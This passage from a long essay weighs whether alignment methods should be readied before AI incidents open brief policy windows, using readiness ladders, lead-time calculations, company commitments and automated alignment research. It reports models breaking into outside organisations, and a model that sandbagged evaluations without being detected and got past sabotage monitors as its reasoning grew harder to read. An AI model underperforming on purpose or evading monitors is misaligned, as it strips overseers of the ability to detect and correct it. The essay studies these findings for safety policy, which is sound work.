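It is also too early to say whether the measures will last. Both pauses are over, as OpenAI intended. The accord's first deadline has not arrived, the evaluators' access lasts only as long as the companies they inspect allow it, and the bills must wait for the Congress that meets in January. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, has begun preparing for the next incident. It plans to serve as a rapid-response body, assessing the causes of a failure and advising Congress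 on what to do.

This case does not show whether OpenAI was unwilling to adopt a costly technique or had none ready to adopt. Sparse training and its cheaper variants were still research projects in July, with no version tested on a model as large as Astra. If OpenAI was unwilling, building such methods in advance would be wasted effort, but if none was ready, that preparation is what was missing. The monitorability tax slightly favours the first explanation, since that option was available and OpenAI did not announce that it had taken it. A proper test would need a method that was finished, had a known cost and was already familiar to OpenAI's engineers when the breach occurred.

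## Whether the evidence carries over to alignment methods

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns governments, but a company may be the one adopting an alignment method, and the method has to work on models that developers replace several times a year. These differences mostly count against preparing early, though some affect what researchers should prepare more than whether they should.

### How finished a method has to be

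An engineer who reads a paper about a training method still has to write the code, get it working on a much larger model and find out what it costs. Methods can therefore be ready to different degrees, which the ladder below sets out.

| Rung | What exists | Where it was enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | A description of what the method would do | Friedman's floating exchange rates |
| 2. Paper | A detailed design, perhaps with a small experiment | The Treasury's 2008 memo, for choosing a direction |
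| 3. Working code | Something other people can run on small models or in limited trials | Positive train control and TCAS, for a law |
| 4. Test at frontier scale | Results and a measured cost on one of the most capable models | Double hulls, whose cost shipyards already knew |
| 5. Draft standard and trained staff | Written requirements, a way to check them, and people who can run the method | OpenAI's monitoring, which it expanded within weeks |

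Friedman's claim requires the least preparation. A book can keep an idea alive, and floating exchange rates needed little more than that, since a government floats its currency by ceasing to defend a fixed rate.

A paper might pass the looser version of Kingdon's feasibility test, but passing the stricter version or his test of tolerable cost requires a measured cost, which means rung 4. Working code also does not get specialists used to a method (Kingdon's "softening up"), so a method can be high on the ladder and still fail because engineers find it strange.

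The accident cases suggest that rung 3 is enough when a government requires the method, because the law gives the industry time to reach the higher rungs. But a high rung does not guarantee adoption, since European plants had used vent filters for years when American regulators rejected them. A company that wants to adopt a method on its own within weeks needs one that is close to rung 5.

Most of the costly alignment techniques are low on this ladder. Training with sparse weights is on rung 3 and has code that works on small models. Connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one only to expose deception is still little more than a suggestion. Using a smaller model that reasons for longer is on rung 4, because OpenAI has roughly measured its cost.

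Outsiders have trouble reaching rung 4 because the frontier models belong to a few companies. The response to the 2026 incidents may help a little. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse OpenAI's models during training and publish its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If Goodfire's tools for looking inside models work there, that family of methods will have been tested at frontier scale.

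It is also harder to show that an alignment method works than to show that a brake does. A railroad can test a brake by driving a train towards a red signal and seeing whether it stops. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use, and tests can miss the problem. After its models broke into outside organisations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without leaving its permitted targets. It still finds the most worrying behaviour hard to detect reliably before release. Anyone preparing a costly method may therefore also have to prepare a test that would convince an engineer it works.

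Governments also need time to prepare. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists 65 things a government might need to do in an AI emergency, such as containing a model that has already been released. A pilot rated whether a government could do 13 of them quickly enough in various imagined crises. In the large majority of cases, it could not without specific preparation. The gap was widest for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, while existing institutions could handle more of the biological and cyber scenarios. Because the pilot covered so few capabilities and at most two people rated each, Mengesha and colleagues treat the results as an illustration. Still, a regulator with nobody able to check an alignment method would struggle to require one, even if the method were finished.

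### A simple model of lead time

A small calculation illustrates how much a shorter lead time might be worth, though nobody has measured its inputs.

Suppose that policy windows last a random time with an average of $m$, and that an open window is equally likely to close in any given month, however long it has already been open. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. If a method has lead time $L$ when the window opens, the chance that it is ready before the window closes is

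$$P = e^{-L/m}$$

The table compares a method that needs 24 months with one that researchers have already brought to within 3 months of use.

| Average window | Ready in time, $L$ = 24 months | Ready in time, $L$ = 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | Practically 0 | 0.05% |
| 6 months | 2% | 61% |
| 10 months | 9% | 74% |
| 24 months | 37% | 88% |

Preparation helps most when windows last about ten months on average. If they last days, even a prepared method comes too late, and only something a company or agency can switch on immediately will work. If they last many years, there is time to start from scratch. Attention after a single event usually lasts a few months, and ordinary legislation usually takes a year or two, which is roughly the range in which preparation helps.

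The last months of preparation are also worth the most. With six-month windows, cutting the lead time from 24 months to 21 raises the chance of being ready from about 2 to 3 percent, while cutting it from 6 months to 3 raises it from 37 to 61 percent. Suppose a funder has two methods that each need 24 months of work, and can pay for 21 months in total. Putting it all into one method gives that method a 61 percent chance of being ready. Splitting it evenly leaves each method 13.5 months short, with an 11 percent chance. This favours finishing a few methods over half-finishing many, provided somebody can tell which ones are worth finishing, since a funder who chooses badly will have a finished method that doesn't suit the crisis.

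The model probably overstates the benefit of preparation. Public concern after Hurricane Dorian fell quickly and then levelled off, which suggests a mixture of short and long windows. If half of all windows average 2 months and half average 24, the overall average is 13 months, and a method with a 3-month lead time is ready before the window closes in 55 percent of cases. A single exponential distribution with the same average gives 79 percent. Even a method that is ready in time may not be adopted.

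### Starting early, missing a window, and committing first

So far the model has started the clock when the window opens. A team that begins today also has the time until then. Suppose the wait for the next window is random too, with an average of $g$. The chance that the method is finished before that window closes is

$$P = \frac{g\,e^{-L/g} - m\,e^{-L/m}}{g - m}$$

If the wait for a crisis averages 24 months and the policy window it opens averages 6, a team that starts a 24-month project now has a 48 percent chance of finishing before the window closes, compared with 2 percent for a team that waits for the crisis. Much of the benefit of preparing comes from starting early, even if the work is unfinished when the crisis comes.

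Windows also recur. A method with a 3-month lead time has a 94 percent chance of being ready in at least one of three separate six-month windows, if the windows are independent. That independence is doubtful, because the second window may be narrower if officials think they dealt with the problem the first time. Recurrence also helps methods that weren't prepared in advance, since work that begins after one incident can be ready for the next. AI windows may come close together. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face breach, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

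The model also changes if a law commits an industry early, as the transport laws did. Only the persuasion time $L_c$ then has to fit inside the window, but the commitment has to survive the engineering time $L_i$. If commitments last $s$ on average, again at random, the chance becomes

$$P = e^{-L_c/m} \times e^{-L_i/s}$$

Suppose the same 24-month method takes 3 months of persuasion and 21 of engineering, with six-month windows. The method has about a 51 percent chance of being completed if the commitment is a law that lasts ten years on average, and about an 11 percent chance if it is a company's promise that lasts one year on average. Both lifetimes are guesses, but the comparison suggests that advocates of an unfinished method have much more to gain from a law than from a promise.

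### Methods that expire

Friedman's money-growth rule became outdated because people changed how they held money. Changes in how developers build models can likewise make an alignment method outdated within months. Researchers have closely followed one example, the practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called monitoring models' chains of thought a promising but possibly fragile opportunity, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which would make it hard for a model to hide its intentions.

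Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability had slowed the company's work in August. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

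OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions in other evaluations. The testers also found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside ordinary-looking text. But OpenAI takes the trend seriously and concludes that auditors need techniques that do not depend on reading a model's reasoning.

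The trend does not seem limited to Astra. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two rough indicators: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it does write. Models that predict text more accurately, or that have certain architectural changes, reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Since developers do all of these things to make models more capable, OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's own pre-release tests and similarly reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

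Shelf life can be added to the illustration. If a method stays useful for $s$ months on average and the next window is $g$ months away on average, both at random, the chance that the method outlasts the wait is

$$\frac{s}{s+g}$$

With a wait of 24 months, a method that typically lasts 12 months has a 33 percent chance of still working when somebody wants it, and one that typically lasts 48 months has a 67 percent chance. A team can improve these odds by retesting and repairing the method on each new generation of models, but preparation then becomes ongoing work instead of a single project.

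How long a prepared method stays usable also depends on what developers choose to do. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would protect methods that rely on reading a model's reasoning, and advocates could draft one now.

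There are other ways to keep prepared work useful for longer. A method that reads a model's internal activity doesn't depend on the model writing honestly, though a new architecture could break it too. A requirement can also outlast the technique that first met it if it specifies a result instead of a design, as the positive train control law does. Researchers would then have to update the test for that result as models change, which may be easier than updating every method that might pass it.

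### Whether AI will shorten the lead time

If AI systems can soon do alignment research themselves, a team might develop a method after the crisis starts and still finish in time. Premise 3, that the window is shorter than the time needed to develop the method, would then be false. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) provides early evidence that AI systems could soon do this research. It describes an AI agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias in language models with minimal human help.

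A larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in documents. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on small open models for about half an hour on one graphics processor. They then shared the scores and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. A separate AI system checked their code for shortcuts, and for each failure the researchers kept one test hidden from the agents.

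For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the score on the hidden test. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a researcher cost $150 an hour.

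The contest was uneven because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts. Chen and colleagues say they do not regard the contest as a direct comparison.

Another of their experiments is closer to what a company would need. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version scored 72 percent after the full process. A company that could do this routinely would need only days to develop some repairs.

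However, researchers already knew how to measure these failures. The agents improved their methods by trying to raise a score, so they would have had no target for a failure that nobody had a test for. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily. They also warn that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and an agent cannot try hundreds of ideas on a problem that takes days to observe.

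The study also leaves the alignment tax uncertain. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The samples were too small to distinguish these drops from chance, so the check could rule out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

None of the repairs took more than half an hour of training on one processor either, so the study provides little evidence about methods that are expensive because they need a lot of computing. Agents might find ways to make sparse training less wasteful, but testing it at frontier scale would still take a great many chips for a long time.

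Automation would shorten only part of the lead time. Suppose a method needs 12 months of invention and another 12 of frontier testing, standard-writing and persuasion. If agents cut the invention time to almost nothing, the lead time would still be 12 months, and the chance of being ready within a six-month window would rise from 2 percent to about 14 percent. Preparation would still matter, but it would shift towards the tests, the computing budget and the people who have to trust the result. Automated research could also speed up the development of more capable models, which would make existing preparations obsolete sooner.

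### When the adopter is a company

OpenAI paused training within days of discovering a problem, and by the time it released Astra, it was monitoring all customer use of the model that involved tools. It described the computing cost as significant but gave no figure. A method on rung 5 could benefit from a window of only a few weeks, which would be far too short to pass a law.

Companies can also adopt less than they promised. In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The November agreements instead let evaluators see models, source code and training data according to what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement and praises the choice of evaluators, but argues that it falls short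 of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the arrangement may still grow into what Altman described. But the pledge had narrowed within two months, and nobody could compel OpenAI to do more.

Competition explains much of this. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that a company that invests in protection against shocks bears the cost, while the benefits spread across society. Companies also resist precise commitments because vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Anthropic's proposals allow it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without those safeguards. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a game-theory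 model to argue that warning shots will not deter a race to build human-level AI, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

Mengesha suggests that companies, cloud providers and governments should file plans with a public registry before a crisis. Each plan would state what event would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. A company might have to post a bond and lose it if the event occurred and it did nothing. Nobody has set up such a registry, and companies have the same reasons to resist it as any other precise commitment. Still, it would be useful for a developer to write down in advance which incident would lead it to adopt a costly alignment method. Its engineers would then know what they were preparing for, and a refusal to name an incident would also be informative.

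### Who promotes a method

The NTSB backed positive train control, and the head of the agency that developed TCAS backed that system. Most alignment techniques have only the backing of the researchers who published them, who usually move on to the next paper. Advocates on the Effective Altruism Forum make a similar complaint about AI policy. They say the field has at least three researchers for every advocate, so many good proposals have nobody to take them to the people who could adopt them.

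Someone replied on the forum that a pipeline should work this way, since many proposals turn out to be impractical or harmful and only the best are worth drafting. That is reasonable, and it fits the calculation above, which favours finishing a few methods. But somebody has to choose those methods and then work on them, and the complaint is that nobody does either.

Advocates who promote a method too early risk losing credibility. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* warns that officials quickly label people "not serious" if they ask for something far outside accepted opinion without seeming to realise it. The officials stay friendly but ignore those people's later suggestions. An advocate who asked a company today to multiply its training costs by a hundred would probably get the same treatment. Asking engineers to try a method on one small model and say what is wrong with it is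 much easier to agree to, and it provides some of the "softening up" that Kingdon thought necessary.

It also raises practical questions that a paper can leave open. When one advocacy group took its model AI legislation to congressional offices, staff often asked which government department would run the proposed office. The group had to study how three departments were organised before it could answer. The equivalent questions for an alignment technique are which team would run it, on how many chips, and which release it would delay. A developer will ask these questions in the first meeting after an incident, and a research team that has never talked to developers is unlikely to have the answers.
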